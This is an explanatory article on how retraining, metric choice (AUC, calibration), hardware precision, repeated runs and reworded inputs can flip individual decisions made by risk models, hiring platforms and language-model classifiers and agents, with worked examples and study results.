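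Almost all of this difference was due to which images happened to be in the test set. Jordan divided the test set in half and picked the quarter of runs that did best on one half. On the other half, those runs were only 0.02 points more accurate than average. Jordan estimates that the runs' true accuracy, meaning their accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images, had a standard deviation of 0.033 points. Training many times and keeping the best run therefore gives a developer almost no more true accuracy than training once.

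In some cases, however, some runs really are better than others. When Jordan adapted BERT-Large, a large language model, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing, true accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points between runs. True accuracy also varied more between runs when the test images were a different kind from the training images, such as sketches instead of photographs.

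Even where the argument holds, average accuracy can stay steady while many individual predictions change. One test image got the right label from 36% of the runs and another from 61%. Jordan found that the errors were nearly independent, so a run that got one of these images right was no more likely than usual to get the other right. Over thousands of images, these gains and losses almost cancel out. Jordan's figures imply that two runs typically disagreed on about 420 of the 10,000 images, with one right and the other wrong, while their total scores differed by only about 20 images.

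With two classes and independent errors, the variance of accuracy between runs is the average disagreement rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of people in the test set. If two runs disagree on 20% of 10,000 people, the standard deviation of accuracy is only about 0.3 percentage points. A developer who retrained the model several times and saw accuracy move between 79.7% and 80.3% might well call the model stable, even though each retraining would change the decisions for about 2,000 people.

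Jordan's evidence shows that variation between runs is harmless to the developer's overall results, but not that it is harmless to a person whose result flips. A borrower refused by one run and accepted by the next gains nothing when someone else's result changes in the opposite direction. Black and colleagues ask what could justify an adverse decision when an equally accurate model would have treated the person better. The lender can't answer that it chose the more accurate model, because the two runs are equally accurate if Jordan is right.

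## Why models with the same AUC can decide differently

A developer may use AUC to choose between two equally accurate models, and researchers often use it to judge criminal risk tools. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, cite a systematic review that found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools that courts use before trial. But two models with the same AUC can still flag different people, because AUC depends on how many pairs of people a model orders correctly, not on which pairs.

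To calculate AUC, an auditor pairs every person who had the outcome with every person who did not. AUC is the share of these pairs in which the model ranks the person who had the outcome higher, with a tie counting as half. Suppose P1 and P2 will reoffend and N1 and N2 will not, which makes four pairs. Two models rank these people as follows.

| Rank by predicted risk | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
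| 1 (highest) | P1 | P2 |
| 2 | N1 | N2 |
| 3 | P2 | P1 |
| 4 (lowest) | N2 | N1 |

Model A makes one ranking mistake, placing N1 above P2. Model B also makes one, placing N2 above P1. Each orders three of the four pairs correctly, so both have an AUC of 0.75. If a court detains the two people with the highest scores, it detains P1 and N1 under model A and P2 and N2 under model B, so the models disagree about all four people. Their accuracy is also the same, since each is right about two of the four.

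AUC loosely limits how much two models can disagree, much as accuracy does. When two models rank a reoffender and a non-reoffender in opposite orders, one of them must be wrong, so two models with the same AUC can disagree on at most 2(1 − AUC) of these pairs. At an AUC of 0.75, the limit is half the pairs, and models A and B reach it. AUCs for pretrial tools range from 0.64, where the limit is 72%, to 0.73, where it is 54%.

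AUC sets no such limit on the order of two reoffenders, or of two non-reoffenders, because its calculation leaves those pairs out. Even two models with a perfect AUC of 1 can therefore select different people. If a support programme has one place, one model may select P1 and the other P2.

AUC can also change when no decision does. If model A swapped P1 and N1, its AUC would fall from 0.75 to 0.5, but the court would still detain the same two people. And decisions can change when AUC does not. Suppose model A's scores are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the court detains everyone who scores at least 0.5. Halving all the scores preserves their order, so AUC stays at 0.75, but now nobody reaches 0.5 and the court detains no one. (A court that always detained the top two would make the same decisions as before.)

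### How little one patient counts

In a large dataset, one person's rank has almost no effect on AUC. Of the 40,830 heart-attack patients in the GUSTO-I data, 2,851 died within 30 days and 37,979 survived, which makes about 108 million pairs of one patient who died and one who survived. Moving one patient who died from the bottom of the ranking to the top, with everyone else in the same order, would raise AUC by only 0.00035. Moving a survivor would change it by less than a tenth of that. The 108 million pairs are only 13% of all possible pairs of patients. Nearly all the rest consist of two survivors, and AUC is the same whichever of the two the model ranks higher.

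In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) examined how much patients' predicted risks change when a model is retrained, which AUC can conceal. They trained a penalised logistic regression with eight features on the whole dataset, and then on a random 500 of the patients, 35 of whom had died. They then retrained each model on bootstrap resamples and compared the predicted risks.

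| | Trained on 40,830 patients | Trained on 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| AUC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Mean absolute difference from the original risk, average patient | 0.0028 | 0.023 |
| The same, least stable patient | 0.027 | 0.14 |
| Resampled risks for a patient with an original risk of 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | about 0 to 0.8 |

The higher AUC of the model trained on 500 patients is little reason to prefer it, because with 35 deaths an AUC of 0.82 has a standard error of about 0.04. The AUCs are probably also too high, because Riley and colleagues appear to have measured each one on the same patients used to train the model.

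Checking the AUC of the retrained models would not have revealed the problem either. When Riley and colleagues applied the models from the small resamples to the original 500 patients, 95% of the AUCs fell between 0.77 and 0.82, a range a doctor might reasonably call stable. But at a treatment threshold of 0.1, some patients with an originally predicted risk of 0.2 had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in a retrained model.

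### Why the ranking survives when the risks do not

The simulation by Riley and Collins helps to explain how AUC can hold steady while predicted risks change so much. They trained penalised logistic regressions on 1,000 samples of 100 people each. Half the people in the simulated population have the outcome, and only one feature predicts it. Ranking people by that feature gives an AUC of about 0.86. The models were also trained on ten features of pure noise.

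Riley and Collins found that predicted risks varied more between models for smaller groups, and most for individuals. For the whole population, the average predicted risk lay between 0.42 and 0.58 in 95% of the models. For people with low values of the real feature, the average ranged mostly from 0.1 to 0.3, so one model's estimate for this group could be three times another's. For a single person, the estimates ran from 0.14 to 0.85.

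Much of this variation leaves AUC unchanged. A logistic regression adds a constant to each person's weighted sum, and changing the constant raises or lowers everyone's risk without changing their order. Changing the weight on the real feature also preserves the order, as long as the weight is positive and the noise features have no weight. Suppose the constant is zero and a person's value on the real feature is 2, which makes their true risk 0.88. A model with a weight of 0.5 puts their risk at 0.73, and a model with a weight of 2 puts it at 0.98. Both models rank the population identically, so they have the same AUC. Only weights on the noise features can reorder people, and the penalty keeps those small.

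### Nineteen ways to predict heart disease

Instability of this kind also occurs in large studies. In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models*, published in the BMJ, Li, Sperrin and colleagues (2020) compared 19 techniques for predicting who would develop cardiovascular disease within ten years. They used the records of 3.66 million patients at 391 general practices in England. The techniques included random forests, neural networks and QRISK3, an established British risk score. All 19 had an AUC of about 0.87.

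The models predicted widely different risks for the same patients. For patients whose QRISK3 risk was between 9.5% and 10.5%, one random forest predicted risks from 2.9% to 9.2%, and one neural network predicted risks from 2.4% to 7.2%. Of the 223,815 patients whom QRISK3 placed above a treatment threshold of 7.5%, 57.8% would fall below it with another model.

AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, not on the size of the risks it predicts. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that assigns a risk of 50.2% or 50.3% to every patient who fell ill and 50% to everyone else. Its AUC would be perfect, but it would be useless to a doctor. They also note that ranking two patients with risks of 1% and 1.5% in the wrong order can lower the AUC as much as making the same mistake with risks of 10% and 20%. Because most patients have low risks, the AUC largely reflects how well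 a model ranks patients whose risk is too low to treat.

Part of the disagreement was ordinary error, though. Many patients move away or die of something else before the ten years are up, and several of the machine-learning methods counted these patients as healthy. That made the predicted risks too low, which is why all the ranges above lie below 10%. A competent developer could have noticed this by checking calibration and rejected the models, so this part of the disagreement is a poor example of arbitrariness.

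But it doesn't explain the width of the ranges. If the random forest had only underestimated everyone's risk in the same way, patients whom QRISK3 placed within one percentage point of each other would have stayed close together, but their predictions spread over more than six points. When Li and colleagues removed the patients with incomplete follow-up, the predictions changed in size but varied as much as before.

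An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making* (Pate, Emsley and colleagues, 2019), avoids the problem because all its models were survival regressions, which allow for patients who leave early. It started with the features of QRISK2, the version English doctors were using at the time, and added others step by step. In data on 3.8 million patients, the simplest and fullest models had nearly the same Harrell's C (a version of AUC for survival data), between 0.86 and 0.87. Yet women with a risk of 9–10% under the simplest model, just below the 10% threshold for prescribing a statin, had risks from 4.4% to 16.3% under the fullest. The range for men was similar.

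The calendar year made the largest difference. Cardiovascular disease was becoming less common by about 4% a year, which the simpler models ignored. Over ten years, such a trend would turn a risk of 10% into one of just under 7%. Among patients who see a doctor in the same year, adjusting for the trend lowers every risk but doesn't change their order. A developer who judges models by AUC therefore has almost no reason to include the trend, even though it determines whether many patients get a statin. The models were not equally good in this respect, because those that ignored the decline were out of date, but AUC was the wrong measure for detecting this.

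### More data or different choices

Recent clinical studies more often report individual stability alongside AUC. In the most thorough of these, *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (2025), Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues compared the risks of malignancy that thousands of models gave the same 100 patients with ovarian tumours. In one set of models, only the training sample varied. In the other, they also varied the type of model and its settings, how they measured tumours and filled in missing values, and which hospital supplied the training data (Leuven, Rome or Malmö). They trained each of the resulting 594 combinations on 100 training samples. To study large samples, they generated synthetic patients who resembled the real ones.

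| Training patients | What varied | Average AUC | Average width of a patient's 95% range | Models that differ from the majority decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | Sample only | 0.92 | 0.22 | 6% |
| 2,000 | Sample only | 0.92 | 0.10 | 2% |
| 10,000 | Sample only | 0.93 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 400 | Sample, model, data and hospital | 0.92 | 0.46 | 12% |
| 2,000 | Sample, model, data and hospital | 0.93 | 0.41 | 11% |
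| 10,000 | Sample, model, data and hospital | 0.93 | 0.39 | 11% |

The decisions in the last column use a risk of 0.1 as the threshold for recommending surgery. The average AUC is nearly the same in every row, but the average range for a patient varies from 0.04 to 0.46. More data removed most of the variation due to the sample but little of the variation due to the researchers' choices and the hospital.

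Some models can be much worse than the average AUC suggests. With 10,000 training patients and everything varied, the AUC of individual models ranged from 0.83 to 0.98, and some models were badly calibrated. A hospital that tested its model would have rejected some of these, so the figure of 0.39 overstates the disagreement between models that a hospital could defend equally well. The rows where only the sample varied are better evidence that models of similar AUC can disagree, because the AUCs were much closer there, from 0.89 to 0.93 with 400 patients. The study may also have missed some disagreement, because Barreñada and colleagues always used the same six features, and another team might have chosen different ones.

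A January 2026 study of deep vein thrombosis, *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, also reports that models with similar overall performance gave individuals very different predictions. Models usually differ less in their decisions than in their predicted risks. *Loss function influence on hyperparameter optimization for observational healthcare prediction models*, from May 2026, compared models tuned for the best AUC with models tuned for other goals. Many gave patients very different probabilities but usually agreed on more than 70% of classifications, so more than a quarter of patients could still get a different decision.

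### Calibrated and still inconsistent

Calibration seems the natural second check because it concerns the size of the predicted risks, which AUC ignores. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, very few validation studies of criminal risk tools report it. Checking calibration would expose a model whose scores had all been halved, and it did expose the models that counted departed patients as healthy. But calibration, like AUC, is measured over groups, so it can't rule out disagreement about individuals.

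The two models that scored people by age alone and by earlier arrests alone show how large the disagreement can be. Suppose there are 100 people in each of four categories, with these numbers of reoffenders:

| | Earlier arrests | No earlier arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 80 | 40 |
| Older | 40 | 20 |

The age model gives all 200 young people a score of 0.6, because 120 of them reoffend, and gives the older people 0.3. The arrest model gives 0.6 to everyone with earlier arrests and 0.3 to everyone without. Both models are perfectly calibrated, and both have an AUC of 0.65 and, at a threshold of 0.5, an accuracy of 65%. These three standard measures do not reveal that the models disagree about half the people, namely the young people without earlier arrests and the older people with them.

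Under a stricter kind of calibration, predicted risks must match actual rates for every combination of features. Two models that use the same features and meet this standard must give each person the same risk. The age model fails it because it predicts that 60% of young people without arrests will reoffend when only 40% do. In this example, a model that met the standard would give both disputed groups 0.4 and have an AUC of 0.73, so a developer who had both features should use neither of the original models. With a realistic number of features, though, most combinations occur only once or never, so nobody can check whether a model is calibrated for them. Riley and colleagues say that calibration in such fine groups may be impossible without an enormous dataset.

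In Riley and Collins's simulation, the calibration curves of the 1,000 models became fairly stable with samples of 385 people, the minimum that a standard calculation recommends for that population. Even then, the models' risk estimates for the same person varied a great deal. Calibration curves can give some warning of this instability if an auditor draws one for each retrained model. When Riley and colleagues did this for GUSTO-I, the curves spread widely with 500 patients and hardly at all with 40,830. But a single good curve from the finished model is weak evidence that individual predictions are stable.

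The contrast is sharpest in a study of acromegaly, a disorder of excess growth hormone. In *MRI-based radiomics prediction of somatostatin receptor ligand response in acromegaly*, Ruiz, Mateu-Estivill and colleagues (2026) used brain scans of 49 patients to predict who would respond to a standard drug. They tested the stability of a logistic regression with three automatically chosen features. Its AUC was 0.73 (the 0.80 in the abstract is for a version with hand-picked features). Its calibration slope was 1.08, where 1 means the predicted risks are neither too extreme nor too moderate. By these measures, the model ranked patients moderately well and was well calibrated.

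Ruiz and colleagues then repeated the whole procedure on 1,000 resamples. On average, 26% of the new models classified a patient differently from the original. For six of the 49 patients, most of the new models gave the opposite classification, so the same learning process would usually not have produced the original model's prediction for them. With only 49 patients, the good calibration may also be partly luck.

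### Recalibrating near-equal models

If poor calibration causes some disagreement, correcting it might make models with similar AUCs disagree less. *Trustworthy Calibration or Vulnerability?* (Cavus, 2026) tested this on nine credit datasets. An automated tool trained up to 20 models on each dataset, and Cavus kept those with an AUC within 5% of the best. Cavus then applied three standard corrections to each model, which use a separate set of cases to convert its scores into better probabilities, and measured how often the other models disagreed with the best one at a threshold of 0.5.

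In the five datasets where the models were clearly miscalibrated, the corrections reduced disagreement. Cavus reports that for people in the rarer class, it fell from an average of 13.8% to between 8.4% and 9.8%, depending on the method. One of these methods, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve that preserves the order of the scores, so it leaves every model's AUC unchanged. It still changed how often the models agreed, which comparing their AUCs could not have predicted.

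Some of the improvement may be less valuable than it looks. In one of the datasets, the common outcome is 20 times as frequent as the rare one. A well-calibrated model will seldom give anyone in that dataset at least a 50% chance of the rare outcome, so the corrected models may agree partly because they put nearly everyone in the common class. A lender that uses a threshold below 50% might see a smaller benefit, or none.

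In two small datasets, of 1,000 and 1,319 people, the models were already well calibrated, and the corrections made calibration worse and increased disagreement. Cavus suggests that the corrections fitted noise because they had only 200 to 264 cases to learn from, and that this shifted each model's scores slightly differently near the threshold. This is plausible, particularly for isotonic regression, a flexible method that replaces the scores with a series of steps, but it rests on two datasets, and Cavus presents the role of sample size as a conjecture. A developer who recalibrates a model should measure self-consistency before and after.

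### When a good AUC does go with stable decisions

When a model has very little training data, adding more improves both AUC and stability, but AUC levels off much sooner. In the ovarian study, models trained on 400 patients came within 0.01 of the AUC they would reach with 10,000. The average range of a patient's predicted risk, however, shrank to less than a fifth of its width between those two sample sizes. A developer who stops collecting data when AUC stops rising will usually stop before the predictions for individual patients are stable.

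The number of outcomes per parameter is a better guide. In GUSTO-I, the full dataset had about 356 deaths per parameter, and the sample of 500 patients had about four. Riley and colleagues' rule for the minimum sample size requires about seven. With hundreds of outcomes per parameter, a model with a good AUC is also likely to give stable risks when the training sample changes. The risks can still change with the modelling choices, as they did for the 3.8 million English patients.

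A weak model can also make stable predictions if it has few parameters and many outcomes to learn from. *Predicting 7‐year‐olds mental health in the perinatal period* (Butler, Spirtos and colleagues, 2026) used information from pregnancy and birth to predict which of 6,021 English children would have poor mental health at the age of seven. Its logistic regression had 13 parameters and 304 affected children to learn from, about 23 for each parameter. The AUC was 0.66, yet retraining the model changed a child's predicted risk by an average of 0.008, a fifth of the median risk of 0.04. The model was still wrong about 656 of the 750 children it placed at high risk, who did not have poor mental health at seven.

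Butler and colleagues' results also show why distance from the threshold matters. A child with an original risk of 0.2 had resampled risks from 0.10 to 0.30, a wide range if a doctor wants to tell the parents the child's risk. But the whole range was above the threshold of 0.08, so the decision stayed the same. *Predicting 5-year-olds mental health at birth* reports a similar result from an earlier model for French children, where the threshold was also 0.08 and the risks for a child at 0.3 ranged from 0.22 to 0.41. In the English data, almost all the children whose classification changed had an original risk close to 0.08.

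An AUC of 1 means that a model scores everyone with the outcome above everyone without it. If several models have an AUC of 1 and each model's threshold lies between the two groups' scores, they all classify everyone alike, even if they have little else in common. *What a Near-Perfect AUROC Does Not Show*, an October 2026 study of blood tests for sepsis, repeated its selection of genes on 200 resamples. The AUC on separate validation data was 1.000 in 199 of them, although the selections drew on 109 different genes. The instability in which genes were selected affects what a biologist can conclude about them, but need not affect any patient's diagnosis.

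Few models that predict human behaviour come near such an AUC, and without a gap some people will always score close to the threshold. Even with all 40,830 patients, Riley and colleagues found that how people with a predicted risk very close to 0.1 were classified still depended on the resample.

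## Testing a fixed model with repeated and slightly changed inputs

An auditor often can't retrain a model, for example because a vendor runs it as an online service. The auditor can still test the fixed model by changing only things that should not affect its predictions. The mildest test is to run the same input again. Stronger tests involve running the model on other hardware, altering a record slightly, or rewording the same facts. The larger the change, the harder it is to show that it should not affect the prediction.

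These tests don't replace retraining. A logistic regression can give the same prediction each time a person's data is entered, even if half of the retrained models would classify that person differently. A language model can change its answer between two runs without being retrained.

### The same input again

The simplest test is to give a model the same input repeatedly. In early 2026, the campaign group Privacy International did this with two recruitment platforms, Talenteria and Manatal, which score applicants by how well they match a job (*Humanless Resources?*, July 2026). Staff created ten identical listings for a legal officer and applied to each with the same CV. Talenteria's scores ranged from 5.5 to 7.23 out of 10. For a technologist job, its scores for identical applications ranged from 1.9 to 3.3. Manatal gave eight of ten technologist applications a match of 28% and gave the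 other two different scores. When staff used a CV written by ChatGPT, Manatal's scores for one job included both 55% and 78%.

Staff then set Talenteria to reject applicants who scored below 6. Two of the ten legal officer applications, which all used the same CV, scored below that. If the platform had applied the rule, two of those ten applications, chosen at random, would have had different outcomes 36% of the time. Instead, it left both low-scoring applications unsorted. It also rejected two technologist applications that scored 2.83 but not others with the same score. An auditor should therefore record what happens to the applicant as well as the score.

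Before calling such differences arbitrary, the auditor has to rule out hidden differences between the attempts. The listings might have differed in some way that staff could not see, but Talenteria's scores also varied when staff sent ten identical applications to a single listing, according to Privacy International's *Technical Annex* (2026). The software might also have changed. In its reply to the group, Talenteria (2026) wrote that it releases a new version about once a month. Repeats should be close together in time, because two attempts several weeks apart might not test the same system.

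The group's test of AI video interviews is weaker evidence because the sessions were not identical. Staff read out the same scripted answers in 16 sessions, and the scores for the legal officer job ranged from 4.9 to 6.0. But the software generated different follow-up questions each time and sometimes repeated a question. The range of scores therefore doesn't show that the platform scores one fixed interview inconsistently, though an applicant might find the difference just as unfair.

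Talenteria acknowledged some variability and noted that human reviewers may also weigh the same CV differently. It has since replaced the GPT-4-generation OpenAI models it used during the test and changed how it calculates scores, so the figures may not describe the current product. The comparison with people is fair, but Privacy International did not test human recruiters, so we can't tell from its results whether they would have been more consistent than the platforms. There is some evidence of this kind for lung scans. *Automated interstitial lung abnormalities detection at CT* reports that a program gave the same scan an identical score when it ran again. Human readers who assessed scans twice were less consistent, with a weighted kappa of about 0.76 between their two readings. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The weighted version gives partial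 credit for near misses.)

As with retraining, a few repeats can miss rare reversals. If a system reverses a decision one time in 20, there is a 60% chance that ten runs will all agree.

### Why language models vary

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*.

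Greedy decoding often gives different text for the same prompt, even though it should give the same text every time. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) repeated identical prompts at a temperature of zero and found that GPT-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and Llama 3.1 8B in about 9%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

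Rounding explains much of this. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it starts with 1.00, each sum rounds back to 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. A busy server processes requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order of the additions. A person's result may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at the time.

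The effect is largest when the model gives similar probabilities to different tokens. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured how much token probabilities vary across several kinds of processor and batch sizes. The variation was negligible for probabilities close to 0 or 1 but significant between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model decides by writing "approve" or "refuse", the applicants whose decisions are most likely to change are those for whom the two words are about equally probable, like people near a classifier's threshold.

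Two different texts can contain the same decision. A model that refuses a loan in two slightly different sentences has treated the applicant consistently, so auditors should compare the decisions and ignore the wording, unless someone will act on the wording too.

### Agents that succeed only some of the time

Consistency matters more when a language model works as an *agent*, carrying out a task in many steps, because an early difference can change the later steps. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a collection of ordinary computer tasks. The agent completed about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% on all ten runs. It therefore completed about 42% of the tasks on some runs and failed them on others.

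Researchers call the stricter measure pass^k. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs of a task, it is the share of all possible sets of k runs in which every run succeeded, averaged over tasks:

pass^k = average of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. An agent that succeeds in eight of ten runs scores 0.8 when k is 1, 0.62 when k is 2 and 0 when k is 10.

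Pass^k combines consistency with ability, so an agent that fails every time scores 0 even though it is perfectly consistent. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency separately. Its *outcome consistency* is the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails on it, and 0 if the agent succeeds half the time. With many runs, outcome consistency equals twice the self-consistency minus one. An agent that succeeds in half of its runs overall can therefore score anywhere from 0, if it succeeds half the time on every task, to 1, if it always succeeds on half the tasks and always fails on the rest.

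Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, with five runs of each. Accuracy improved greatly over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and outcome consistency was modest even for the newest models tested. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to approach a task. The true consistency is probably a little lower than the published figures, because with only five runs, a task that the agent has an even chance of completing will score 0.2 on average instead of 0.

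Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed the randomness from three smaller agents' token choices by using greedy decoding and arithmetic that does not depend on the batch. All three agents still succeeded on some tasks in one run and failed on them in another. The share of tasks that an agent completed in all three runs rose from 13% to 18% for one agent and from 15% to 21% for another, but fell from 22% to 17% for the third.

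Clearer instructions helped the GPT-5 agent more. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share it completed in all three runs rose from 45% to 58%. Its average success also rose, from 58% to 68%, so part of the gain was in ability. But the result suggests that some runs differed because the original instructions could reasonably be read in more than one way. In such cases, the auditor should fix the instructions before attributing the differences to the model.

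### The same model on different hardware

A system can repeat its answers exactly on one computer but give different ones on another. Computers can store and multiply numbers in several formats, and shorter formats are faster but round more. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) compared two common 16-bit formats on the same hardware with greedy decoding. The two formats produced different text for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and the benchmark. A single changed token often altered the rest of the answer.

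In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu measured decisions instead of text. They used a language model with 4 billion parameters to classify 204,204 records by income, employment, mortgage approval or hospital readmission. The model compared two possible answer words, and its decision depended on whether the score for one of them reached a preset threshold. Zhang and Chu then compared these decisions with those the same model made in very precise 64-bit arithmetic.

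| Arithmetic | Processor | Decisions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strict 32-bit | Three types | 0 |
| TF32, which rounds inputs to about three significant digits | Nvidia H100 | 41 |
| TF32 | Nvidia RTX 4090 | 39 |
| BF16, a 16-bit format | Nvidia H100 | 586 |
| FP8, an 8-bit format, in serving software | Nvidia H100 | 3,654 |

TF32 changed about one decision in 5,000, and which people it affected depended on the processor. The published overlap implies that decisions flipped for 22 people on both processors, 19 only on the H100 and 17 only on the RTX 4090. All the flips involved scores close to the threshold, because a rounding error can change a decision only if it is at least as large as the score's distance from the threshold. The effect is tiny compared with that of retraining, but it can appear after an audit, when the vendor moves an approved model to new machines.

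The 8-bit format had a much larger effect. Zhang and Chu used a second language model, with 24 billion parameters, to predict employment for 20,000 people. The model selected 45% of them in strict 32-bit arithmetic and 54% in the 8-bit version, or about 1,900 more people. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.7 percentage points to 4.2, so the model passed a fairness test with a 5-point tolerance. But when Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the gap in the 8-bit version was 5.4 points, and the model failed the test again. The 8-bit version had mainly raised more people above the threshold, and there was no good evidence that it was fairer.

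Rounding can also push decisions in one direction. An Apple processor's default setting cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value. In a small neural network that predicted employment, this flipped 31 decisions, all in the same direction. Of these, 27 were for men, although men made up only 54% of the people whose scores were close enough below the threshold to be flipped. Zhang and Chu present this as an explanation of how arithmetic could affect groups differently, which is reasonable given such small numbers.

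To show that only the arithmetic changed, Zhang and Chu checked a digital fingerprint of the small models' stored parameters and inputs before each run. They also read back the processor's precision settings and compared a known multiplication with its 64-bit result. As a further control, they did strict 32-bit runs, which changed no decisions on any of the three processors, so moving the 4B model to another machine was not enough to cause flips. The 8-bit results don't isolate arithmetic, because that version also rounds the model's stored parameters and runs in different software. They show the effect of deploying a version that a vendor might still describe as the same model.

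Running the input again would not have exposed this problem, because the 8-bit version of the larger model gave identical scores each time. An auditor therefore has to repeat the test on every format and processor the institution might use. For a hosted service, an outsider can't check the arithmetic and has to rely on the vendor's records.

### Nearly identical records

Many records contain small errors, such as a rounded income or a blood pressure reading that would have been slightly different a minute later. A decision that depends on such an error is arbitrary even if the computer processes each record correctly.

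In *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate measure this sensitivity by creating random points close to a case. They start from the distance between the case's score and a threshold of 0.5, then subtract the average change in score at the nearby points:

consistency = |f(x) − ½| − average of |f(x) − f(v)|

Here f(x) is the score of the original case and f(v) is the score of a nearby point. The full measure averages several models' scores in the first term and the changes in those scores in the second, but an auditor with a single model can calculate it too.

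Suppose two applicants both score 0.60, which is 0.10 from the threshold. Four points near the first applicant score 0.59, 0.60, 0.61 and 0.62. These differ from the applicant's score by 0.01 on average, and subtracting that from 0.10 gives a consistency of 0.09. Four points near the second applicant score 0.35, 0.58, 0.62 and 0.66. The average difference is about 0.09, so the consistency is 0.01. The second applicant's decision is less secure, but the original scores don't show this because they are the same.

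The measure can also penalise harmless changes in score. If a case scores 0.60 and every point near it scores 0.90, the consistency is −0.20, although a threshold of 0.5 would give them all the same decision. An auditor who cares about decisions should also count how many nearby points fall on the other side of the institution's own threshold.

Deciding what counts as a nearby input is harder. Changing an annual income by $10 is trivial, but adding one arrest to a criminal record is not, even if both are small steps on the model's numerical scale. For language models, Banerjee and colleagues add noise to the *embedding*, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text. They found that their measure tracks disagreement between near-equal models better than earlier consistency measures did, which could make it useful to auditors who can't retrain the model. But the altered numbers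 may not correspond to anything a person could have written, so the model's response to them is weak evidence of how it would treat a real applicant whose record contained a small error.

### Two photographs of the same patient

Measuring the same person twice avoids having to invent a slightly changed record. *Validation in Zambia of a cervical screening strategy* tested a program that classifies photographs of the cervix. For each of 920 patients, the table compares the program's results on the first two photographs, which were taken at the same visit with the same type of phone.

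| First photograph | Second: normal | Second: indeterminate | Second: precancer or worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 377 | 67 | 15 |
| Indeterminate | 56 | 175 | 33 |
| Precancer or worse | 8 | 19 | 170 |

The two results matched for 79% of patients, with a weighted kappa of 0.72. Most of the other patients had results that differed by only one category, but 23 were classed as normal on one photograph and precancer on the other. Of the 245 patients with at least one result of precancer or worse, 75 (31%) had it on only one of the two photographs, so their result depended on which photograph the clinic used.

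A patient's cervix does not develop precancer between two photographs taken at one visit, but the photographs may contain different information. If one is blurred or misses part of the tissue, a careful doctor might also give the two different results. To separate the causes, an auditor can run each photograph through the program twice to check whether the result changes, and ask a doctor who hasn't seen the program's results whether both photographs are good enough to use. If either is poor, the remedy is better equipment or training. If both are good and their results still differ, the program is too sensitive to details that should not matter.

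Repeat CT scans give more reassuring results for simple measurements. *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers* found average differences of less than 3% for the size and density of vertebrae and less than 4% for the width of the aorta. Heart volume differed by at least 7.5%, although its *intraclass correlation* was 0.94. This statistic is high when differences between patients are much larger than differences between repeat measurements of the same patient, so it can be high even if one patient's result changes noticeably.

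Percentages can also exaggerate a difference when a value is close to zero. *Repeatability of AI-quantified incidental findings on lung cancer screening CT scans* points out that a change from 3 to 9 cubic millimetres of calcium in the heart's arteries is a 200% increase. The change matters only if it moves the patient into another risk category. Repeat scans must also be close enough together in time to rule out a real change in the patient.

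Agents can be tested in a similar way by changing how a screen looks but not how it works. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues made cosmetic changes to the computer desktop, the share of tasks that an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61% to 56%. For an agent based on Kimi 2.5, the share stayed at about 36%.

### The same complaint in 36 styles

People with the same case may describe it very differently to a system that reads free text. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) is the most detailed test of this. It used complaints about banks and other financial firms from a US government database. Two language models each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, one for each combination of two ages, three types of place, two levels of education and three levels of social and economic status. The models were told to change the style but preserve every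 fact. The main test used 1,000 complaints, which produced 72,000 rewritten versions.

Three systems then chose between no action, a remedy without money and a payment. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini each returned a single answer, while a system called Jev returned a probability for each remedy. (Each GPT model judged only the versions it had written itself, so the difference between them may partly reflect the rewriting.)

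| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-5-mini | Jev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of versions with different decisions about payment | 3.8% | 6.3% | 2.6–3.3% |
| Complaints for which the 36 versions did not all agree about payment | 14.6% | 22.9% | 10.0–12.6% |

These percentages look small partly because payments were rare. GPT-4o-mini awarded one for only 8.6% of versions, and GPT-5-mini for 11.4%. The figures imply that if GPT-4o-mini awarded a payment for one version of a complaint, there was about a 22% chance that it would not award one for another. For GPT-5-mini, the chance was about 28%. A customer who deserved a payment might therefore have lost it by wording the complaint differently.

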